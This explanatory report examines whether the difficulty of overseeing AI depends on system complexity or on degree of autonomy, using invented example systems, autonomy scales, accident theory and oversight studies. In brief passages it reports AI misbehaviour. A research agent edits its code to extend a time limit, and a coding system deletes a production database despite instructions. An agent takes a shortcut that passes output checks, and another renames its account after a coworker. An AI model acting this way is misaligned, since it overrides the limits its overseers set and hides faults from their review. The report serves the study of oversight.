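# Does the difficulty of overseeing AI depend on system complexity or on degree of autonomy?

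## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means supervising an AI system to recognise and deal with its failures. People judging how hard a system will be to oversee usually start by rating its autonomy, meaning how much it does without human input. Another approach, from the study of industrial accidents, starts with how many links there are between a system's parts, how visible those links are, and how fast a fault travels along them. The two approaches can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

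### Two example systems

Two invented systems illustrate the disagreement. The first is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software. A programmer gives it a task, and it works for a day in an isolated copy of the program. It rewrites files, runs tests and tries again when a test fails, and nobody approves any of these steps. A person then reviews the result before merging it into the program that customers use.

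The other is an invoice pipeline in a company's accounts department. It has eight steps in a chain, each with one narrow job. A mail reader picks invoices out of the inbox. An extractor copies the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number. A supplier matcher finds the supplier in the company's records, an order checker compares the invoice with what the company ordered, and a fraud scorer rates how suspicious the invoice looks. A supplier-record updater adds any new details, such as a change of bank, to the records. A payment drafter prepares the transfer, and a payment sender carries it out. A person approves every payment before it is sent.

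The coding agent ranks higher when the systems are rated by autonomy. It makes a day's worth of choices between human decisions, whereas the pipeline cannot move money without a person's consent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) states the reasoning for such a rating most plainly, arguing that risks to people rise as users give up more control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives one reason: when an agent acts by itself, people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

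The ranking may still be wrong, because an error has very different effects in the two systems. If the coding agent misreads its task and spends the day on the wrong change, the damage stays in the isolated copy. The reviewer can take a week to check the work, ask a colleague, or delete it all, but may miss a subtler fault because a day's work can be long and hard to read. Now suppose the extractor in the pipeline gets one digit of a bank account number wrong. The matcher finds the supplier by name, the order checker finds a genuine order, and the fraud scorer gives a low score because the supplier is familiar and the amount is ordinary. The updater treats the wrong number as a change of bank and writes it into the records, and the drafter takes the account number from there. The approver therefore sees a known supplier, the right amount, a matching order, and an account number that agrees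 with the company's own file because the error has already changed that file. Once the payment has gone, the company may not get the money back.

Requiring approval can therefore do very little to reduce risk. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) compare an agent that can earn money entirely on its own with one that needs a single simple approval to do so, and they judge the risks to be similar. A defender of the autonomy rating could fairly reply that nobody approves the change to the supplier record, so the pipeline is more autonomous at that step than its payment approval suggests, and that an assessor who rated each step separately might have caught it.

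### Agents and how developers join them

Feng and colleagues use **AI agent** to mean a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a narrower definition, which includes pursuing goals with little or no human oversight. The wider definition suits this question better because it covers agents with little autonomy as well as those with a lot, so we can ask what autonomy adds to the difficulty of oversight.

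Agents typically have two layers, which *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan. An action layer then carries out the plan with tools, for example by opening files, running code or querying databases. An overseer has to check both layers, because the action layer can carry out a bad plan without error.

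In an **agent pipeline**, several agents or automated steps, each with a narrow task, pass work to one another. The simplest form is a fixed chain like the one for invoices, where the output of each step becomes the input of the next. In other designs, a lead agent splits a job, such as a literature review, among specialised subagents that work in parallel. Joining agents creates failures that no agent has on its own. For example, one may pass on incomplete information or fail to request something it needs from another.

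### The terms

**Degree of autonomy** is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. A hand drill turns only while someone holds the trigger, whereas a washing machine fills, heats, rinses and spins after one press of a button. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the tools a system has, so an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. They also treat autonomy as something developers can set independently. They sketch five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and computer, ranging from one that leaves the planning to the user to one whose user can only watch and switch it off.

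**Interactive complexity** is the extent to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unseen or not quickly understood. For example, two doctors who are unaware of each other may prescribe the same patient medicines that are each safe alone but make the patient ill in combination. As a rough test, a system is complex in this sense if no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. This test comes from AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the best-known book on the subject.

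In this report, a system is complex when failures in separate parts of it can interact unexpectedly, whatever its size or the difficulty of its task. An assembly line can have hundreds of stations and remain simple because, as the sociologist Charles Perrow explains in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The invoice pipeline is complex because of links that are missing from its diagram, where it looks like an assembly line. The updater writes to the same records that the matcher, the fraud scorer and the drafter read, so a late step for one invoice changes the early steps for the next. An assessor has to find such links before rating anything, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the same condition for applying Perrow's ideas to an AI deployment.

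**Coupling** is how directly and quickly a change in one part affects others. Cars travelling bumper to bumper are tightly coupled because when the first one brakes, the drivers behind have no time to choose what to do. Longer gaps would create slack, giving the drivers a chance to intervene.

A **common-mode connection** is a part that several others depend on, so a fault in it affects them all. If a single fuse feeds both a freezer and the alarm that warns of thawing, a blown fuse spoils the food and keeps the alarm from sounding. In the invoice pipeline, the supplier records and the language model that the steps share are both common-mode connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, agents with the same base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, although evidence from deployed systems was still limited at the time.

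A **system accident**, or normal accident, is Perrow's term for an accident caused by several small failures interacting unexpectedly. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, retells his everyday example. On the morning of an interview, the coffee pot cracks, the car keys are behind a locked door, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but together they leave no way of getting to the interview. "Normal" means that such accidents follow from the system's design, not that they are frequent.

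Passi and Singh list four things that **oversight** needs: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and intervention in time. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has all four, but from the back seat would have only the first two and could not stop the car. The invoice approver has control over each payment but lacks the observation needed to use it well. **Oversight difficulty** is how hard it is for the people responsible to notice, understand and stop an error before its effect becomes irreversible.

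People cannot approve every action in a long chain, so adding more approvals is not an easy solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends human decisions at chosen points, and advises those who deploy agents to choose these points according to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Complexity here means the complexity of a single action. By that measure, a one-line change to a supplier record is very simple.

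**Loss of control** has no agreed definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found none. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the term covers any case in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it only for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In one case Stix and colleagues give, a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably meets the European definition but clearly doesn't meet the report's.

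For studying oversight, a meaning of "loss of control" closer to the European one is more useful. Control is lost when the responsible people can no longer correct or stop a system in time, whether or not the system resists them. A car skidding on ice, for example, is out of its driver's control even though it has no aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also allows for loss of control to an AI that is unpredictable but doesn't seek power, though it leaves that possibility out of its review of the evidence.

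### Two bodies of research

Research on levels of automation dates from 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. Later researchers refined the scale, and the car industry's levels of driving automation apply the same idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, places itself in this tradition and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues.

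The accident research relevant here took shape with Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* that the book grew out of a request for a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) name a second prominent school, which studies high-reliability organisations, those that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

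### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Oversight depends on complexity, not autonomy" can mean three things. It can mean that complexity predicts the difficulty of oversight better than autonomy does. It can mean that once an assessor knows a system's complexity, the assessor learns nothing more about that difficulty from its autonomy. Or it can mean that autonomy makes oversight harder only by creating complexity, as when an agent with more freedom connects to more software. In all three, "complexity" means interactive complexity and coupling together.

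| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity predicts oversight difficulty better than autonomy does | Across many systems, late or missed errors follow the complexity ratings more closely than the autonomy ratings | Autonomy ratings do as well or better, or trained raters cannot agree on how complex a system is |
| Autonomy adds nothing once the assessor knows the complexity | Developers change a system's autonomy, keep every link as it was, and oversight stays equally hard | Oversight becomes harder or easier when only autonomy changes |
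| Autonomy matters only because it creates complexity | Freer systems form more links, and the extra difficulty disappears when developers block those links | Some extra difficulty remains with the links blocked, for instance because the overseer has stopped paying attention |

Let D be oversight difficulty, C complexity and A autonomy. The redundancy claim is P(D | C, A) = P(D | C), which means that once C is known, learning A doesn't change the probability of any level of difficulty. The causal claim is that autonomy affects difficulty only through complexity (A → C → D). In the simplest case, with no hidden factor behind both autonomy and difficulty, the causal claim implies the redundancy claim, which in turn implies that autonomy cannot be the better predictor. Neither implication holds in reverse. Complexity could be the better predictor without making autonomy redundant, just as a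 flat's size may predict its rent better than its floor does, even though the floor still matters. Redundancy could also hold without the causal chain, if autonomy had no effect on oversight and was merely more common in complex systems.

So the predictive claim requires the least evidence, and it is all that someone choosing between two rating schemes needs. But it is still an empirical claim. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), for example, proposes classifying risks by a system's structure, and acknowledges that this assumes similar structures bring similar risks.

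If developers tend to give their more autonomous agents more tools and access, ratings of autonomy and complexity rise together, and a survey of deployed systems cannot separate their effects. It is more informative to compare systems that rate high on one and low on the other, such as a very autonomous agent in a sandbox and a closely supervised pipeline full of hidden links. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are also more informative. Feng and colleagues describe five versions of a single agent that would suit such an experiment, though they did not measure how hard each version is to oversee.

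Careless measurement can also bias the result. If assessors miss half the links in a system, its autonomy rating may seem to add information when it is only a proxy for the complexity they missed. An apparent refutation of the redundancy claim is therefore credible only if the assessors mapped the links properly.

Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators who find two conditions present after an accident blame those conditions without checking the plants that had both and ran without trouble. A record of AI failures in complex systems is therefore weak support for the predictive claim unless someone has also counted the complex systems that did not fail, and preferably rated all the systems before knowing which had failed.

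## How to measure the difficulty of oversight

To learn whether complexity or autonomy predicts how hard a system is to oversee, an assessor has to measure the difficulty without reference to either. An assessor who scores a system as hard to oversee because it has many hidden links has already assumed that complexity makes oversight hard. Similarly, if "hard to oversee" means that the system rarely asks for approval, autonomous systems are hard to oversee by definition.

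One way to measure the difficulty of oversight is to record what share of a system's errors the responsible people correct in time, and how many hours that takes them. An assessor can estimate both by planting known errors and watching what the usual overseers do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, a definition that mentions neither autonomy nor complexity. This is a worse measure of difficulty because harm also depends on how often a system errs. A system that makes one error a year may do little harm even if nobody could have caught that error, and Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent.

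Researchers should also specify which oversight task the test measures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails or reaches its limits from detecting inadequate behaviour while the system appears to be working. People who are good at taking over may still be bad at detecting inadequate behaviour.

### The four conditions

Counting missed errors doesn't show why people missed them. Passi and Singh's four conditions help explain why, because each can fail separately. The table pairs these conditions with tests an assessor could run.

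| Condition | What the overseer needs | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the system can do and how it tends to fail | Ask the overseer to predict which of ten tasks the system will get wrong, then run them |
| Observation | A view of the steps, assumptions and tools behind a result | Plant an error in a middle step and see whether the overseer can find it from the screen or log |
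| Control | The power to limit the system's tools and data and to forbid actions | Set a limit that gets in the way of the task and check that the system keeps to it |
| Timely intervention | The ability to pause, redirect or undo the work before errors compound | Order a stop without warning and time how long it takes to halt and reverse the effects |

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, which are control, knowledge and observation. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt, for example, is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

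A full log may not help an overseer observe much of what a system does. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh also give an example of weak control, the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

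In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, a team tests how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory work. In one task, an agent had to use video data to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and off. The laboratory computes averages for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the agent's output. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

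Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as either planted or swinging. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher's quick check for such analyses was to plot the left and right legs and see whether they alternate. This exposes some upstream mistakes, but it can miss a one-frame shift because the legs may still appear to alternate.

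These cases mean that an assessor has to plant flawed methods as well as wrong answers. A test that checked only final answers would count the fly analysis as a success, although the same shortcut could fail badly with a less typical fly.

The fieldwork consists of a few episodes from one laboratory, without counts, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are. The team examined outputs and logs after each run rather than watching the agents continuously, so the episodes are better evidence about reviewing an agent's work afterwards than about stopping it midway. Team members were also looking for faults, which probably made them more thorough than ordinary users.

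### The time available

Oversight has a deadline. For each error, the overseer succeeds only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the effect cannot be undone,

with both sides counted from the moment the error occurs.

Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared drive and moves files it classes as obsolete to a bin that deletes them after 72 hours. It wrongly moves a signed contract. A colleague notices the contract is missing after 40 hours, an administrator takes 6 hours to trace the loss to the agent, and restoring the file takes another 2. The total is 48 hours, so the company recovers the contract with a day to spare. If the same agent makes the same error on a Friday evening and nobody looks for the contract until 66 hours later, the total is 74 hours and the contract is lost.

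Both autonomy and complexity can affect this sum. Requiring the agent to get approval for its list of files could cut the time to notice an error to minutes, provided the approver reads the list. Linking the drive to a second agent that cancels any contract without a file would bring the deadline forward to the moment of cancellation. All these times vary from one error to the next, so an assessor should report the share of errors for which the condition holds rather than an average, which could hide the Friday evening cases.

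The time to notice an error can take up most of a long agent run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

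Acting can take longer than it looks, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company was supposed to ask a coworker for information. Instead, it renamed its own chat account after the coworker, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

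These figures describe how agents handled one another's errors, and there was no human overseer for comparison. An AI model did the annotation, and the sample excludes runs in which agents caught an error and went on to succeed. The gaps are long partly because a symptom was defined as the step where the faulty final output appeared or the run ended. Still, the unused evidence suggests that someone who knew where to look could often have noticed the errors sooner.

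### The review load ratio

Overseers also need enough hours. The **review load ratio** is the hours of human review that a system needs in a day divided by the hours available:

L = (N × r × t) / H

One working measure of the difficulty of oversight, though not an established one, is Nrt/H, the review hours needed each day divided by the hours available. N is the number of outputs a day, r the share that needs review, t the hours a proper review takes, and H the hours qualified reviewers have each day. If the ratio is above 1, reviewers have to skip or rush some of the work.

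The share r can differ a lot between systems that look equally good. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers modelled a rule that accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They set each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the evidence from the second half supported, with 95% confidence, a reliability of at least 76%.

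Reliability here means the share of all cases that end with the right verdict:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a the accuracy of those cases, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of its accepted verdicts were right, against 78% for GPT-5.4.

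Suppose a hospital has 500 audits and 16 hours of reviewers' time a day, and each review takes six minutes. GPT-5.4 would need 19.6 hours of review and Sonnet 5 would need 14.8. The ratios of required to available time are about 1.2 and 0.9, so the hospital could staff the review of Sonnet 5 but not of GPT-5.4. An autonomy rating based on when people intervene would not separate the two systems, because both do the same job and finish it before a person steps in. The quality of a system's confidence signal can evidently also affect the difficulty of oversight, so neither autonomy nor complexity should be expected to explain all of it.

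The main weakness of this result is that nobody carried out the human reviews. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, and calculated that this figure could fall to 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4 before the system no longer qualified. But 90% may be harder to reach for Sonnet 5, because its confidence is a better guide to its errors and so more of the cases sent to its reviewers are wrong. The share would be roughly 54%, against 36% for GPT-5.4, if the accuracies from the first half of the data carry over to the second.

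Comparisons at a single target are also noisy. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen had the better confidence signal. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available threshold far overshot the target. An assessor should therefore compare systems across a range of targets.

### Whether reviewers find the errors

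A ratio below 1 shows only that reviewers have enough time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people with time to check would find planted errors. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, with code written by a coding agent. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

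Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but many of these extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants obtained evidence of the defect through relevant checks in 35 tasks. In five of those, they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

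An assessor who relied on the participants' own impressions would have overlooked most of their failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time spent was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they did not. This doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the other defects, since people who found a defect also had to repair it. But an assessor who sets t in the review load ratio to the time reviewers currently spend will underestimate the load if that time is too short to find and fix errors.

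The 39% is not a general rate for coding agents. The tasks were short, and one participant admitted to checking less because the stakes felt low. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another under the same oversight arrangement, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. To compare two systems fairly, an assessor needs planted errors of similar subtlety and overseers of similar skill, because a difference in either could change the results.

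### Oversight in ordinary work

Interviews give a better idea of what people usually do than planted errors, which measure what people can do in a test. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their work. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents run, perhaps because they had already broken the work into small tasks.

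Many developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing. They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Silent defects get past reviewers who rely on passing tests. Some developers were stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system.

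The interviews also show that a review load ratio can miss some of the hours spent on oversight. Developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because an agent that fixes one problem may change code elsewhere. The time t should cover all these rounds, and a full account of oversight would add the hours spent on limits and plans. However, the researchers did not measure these hours or test how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the tasks they gave to agents were relatively small. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about the oversight of agents that work for a day at a time.

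In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checking.

The ten-step figure describes the systems' autonomy more than the difficulty of overseeing them. A step may be a web search or a bank transfer, and the figure doesn't show what the person at the end of the ten steps looked at or caught. Respondents could skip any question, and many probably came from the researchers' networks. The data are from 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed rates.

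Such surveys also have a selection problem. The teams deliberately chose simple designs because they could control them. If systems that are hard to oversee seldom reach production, a survey of production systems will include few of them and will understate the link between any design feature and oversight difficulty.

### Why approval counts mislead

Organisations can easily count approvals because the software logs each one. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. It is a position paper based on other people's research and users' own accounts, so it does not establish how quickly attention fades. Even so, calculating how much time users have to review each request is enough to show the problem.

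If an agent asks for 300 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to judge properly, reviewing them all takes 10 hours. If the approver has only two and a half hours, the review load ratio is 4 and each request gets 30 seconds. The log will still record that a person approved every action. If the company responds to an incident by requiring approval for another 100 actions a day, the number of approvals rises by a third and the time for each falls to under 23 seconds. Measured by the number of approvals, oversight has improved, even though the approver is now less likely to catch an error.

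The approval rate is no more helpful. If the approver accepts 299 of 300 requests, the agent may be excellent or the approver may have stopped reading. Planting a few harmless but clearly wrong requests among the real ones would help to tell these apart. Even an attentive approver can fail this test if the request doesn't show the relevant facts, as in the invoice pipeline, where the false account number matches the company's own records. Some of the planted errors should therefore start several steps before the approval screen.

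## Rating autonomy, and what the rating predicts

Most scales of autonomy describe what a system leaves for a person to do, so approvals are central to them, even though counting approvals is a poor way to measure oversight. An assessor can apply such a scale quickly, knowing only who chooses each action, who carries it out and what the person is told about it. Human-factors researchers have been testing since the early 1990s whether the resulting rating predicts how well people cope with errors.

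### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale rates a single decision or task. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes and carries out every decision |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those |
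| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows or ignores the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a set time | Can veto the choice within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never find out |
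| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

If the person overseeing it goes on holiday, a level 5 system stops acting because nobody approves its actions, whereas a level 6 system carries on because nobody vetoes them. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the person, so the scale mixes a system's authority with the information it gives. The levels are also only ranks. The step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, so an average of several ratings has no clear meaning.

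If the assessor rates the job the owner hands over, the invoice pipeline is at level 5, because it prepares a payment and sends it if a person approves. The coding agent is at level 7, because it changes the program in its isolated copy and then presents the result.

Another rater could reasonably give different numbers. Someone who rates the last action with effects outside the system would put both at 5, because the coding agent's changes reach customers only if the reviewer approves the merge. Someone who rates the least supervised step might put both at 8, because the supplier-record updater can change a bank account number that people would see only if they opened the record, and the coding agent tries and discards edits that appear only in its log. The coding agent is two levels above the pipeline by one convention and equal to it by the other two. An assessor should write down which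 action a rating refers to and separately rate any step that can change shared data.

Experts can have the same trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an attempt to check how two process experts and a nuclear engineer had rated six realistic scenarios in a nuclear plant simulator by reproducing the ratings from technical records. These records included how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators stepped in by hand. The attempt failed to match the experts' ratings, and different formulas gave such different answers that almost any rating of a scenario was possible. This is more of a problem for rating a whole work situation, in which dozens of devices switch on and off, than for rating one well-defined function.

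Jamieson and Skraaning describe similar difficulties in two industries in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Several airlines began with a policy that ranked flight-deck automation in a simple series of levels. They revised it with experience, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that have no single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning are committed critics of such scales, and they acknowledge that the car industry has adopted one. But an assessor who tries to give a pipeline of eight agents a single level faces the same problem as the airlines.

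### Stages and user roles

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made ratings more specific in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one machine may draw attention to abnormal symptoms, another may combine them into a diagnosis, a third may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump may deliver it. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, or the other way round.

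In the invoice pipeline, the mail reader and extractor acquire information, and the supplier matcher, order checker and fraud scorer analyse it. The payment drafter selects an action and the payment sender carries it out. Both the pipeline and the coding agent acquire and analyse information without a person. At the last two stages, the pipeline waits for approval before paying, while the coding agent makes its edits without waiting. Because the coding agent is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at two, it has the higher **degree of automation**, as researchers call this combined ranking. The comparison leaves out the supplier-record updater, which selects and carries out changes to the records without approval.

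Some pairs of systems have no inherent order of autonomy. If one hospital automates diagnosis more and another automates treatment more, an assessor can rank them only by deciding how much each stage counts, and researchers have no established weights for this.

Feng and colleagues replace the ten levels with five for AI agents, and define each by the user's role. Their running example is an agent whose user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

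| Level | Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries or code while the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
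| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or consent to an important action | Removes the obstacle, accepts or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around obstacles | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

The invoice pipeline fits level 4. The coding agent is at level 4 if the rater counts the review before merging, and close to level 5 if the rater counts only the day's work in the isolated copy. So the two systems, which the older scale rates differently, may get the same rating on this one. Feng and colleagues also suggest that level 5 may be justifiable when an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. Isolation gives the coding agent's reviewer time to find mistakes, but it is not part of the rating.

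Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. On their view, a company that replaces the language model in its invoice pipeline with a better one doesn't raise the pipeline's autonomy, as long as people still approve the same actions.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with what they call an assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it is rated level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then offers advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds. The least user involvement the agent needed to succeed determines its level.

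This procedure fits poorly with their own definition. A better model will need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer has designed it to stop for approval at every step. The assigned level is closer to the most autonomy an agent could have while still doing its job well. An assessor could better measure the autonomy it has in use by watching it work and recording which actions go ahead without a person's involvement.

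### Autonomy in law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act makes autonomy one factor in how much oversight a high-risk system needs. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14(3) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it to adopt, or do both.

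These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

Article 14 prescribes no scale for "level of autonomy" and does not mention the links between a system's parts. An assessor could still consider those links under "risks" or "context of use", so the Act does not require anyone to rely on autonomy alone. Article 14's fourth paragraph comes closer to describing what makes oversight work. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, and must remain aware that they may trust it too much.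 The provider of a system with a low autonomy rating would still have to meet these requirements where they are appropriate and proportionate.

Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind treated an AI system's ability to complete certain long tasks alone as a risk threshold. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body also issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of these, for example by giving the agent a new tool for editing a database. An inspector would therefore see some of the system's connections, even though the level on the certificate describes only the user's role.

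### The lumberjack effect

A law that ties oversight to autonomy assumes that autonomy affects oversight. The best-known prediction about how it does so is the **lumberjack effect**, the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens human performance when the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

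Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. While the software works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate and have less to do. If it fails or makes an error, they should do worse than surgeons with a less automated version.

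The usual explanation is that operators lose **situation awareness**, their knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next. People check a machine less often if it has worked well for a long time, and they may use the time it saves them for other jobs. If the machine also chooses the actions, they lose more awareness, because choosing actions oneself helps to keep the situation in mind. Over months or years, they may also lose the skill to do the work by hand. When the machine fails, they take longer to notice, longer to work out what has happened and perhaps longer to act, while the deadline for preventing harm stays the same.

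Reliability, as well as autonomy, contributes to this. A highly automated machine that fails every ten minutes will keep its operator alert. The prediction is most worrying for systems that do nearly everything and rarely fail.

### The evidence from 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the lumberjack effect in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and again by outcome. They treated outcomes as tied if they did not differ significantly.

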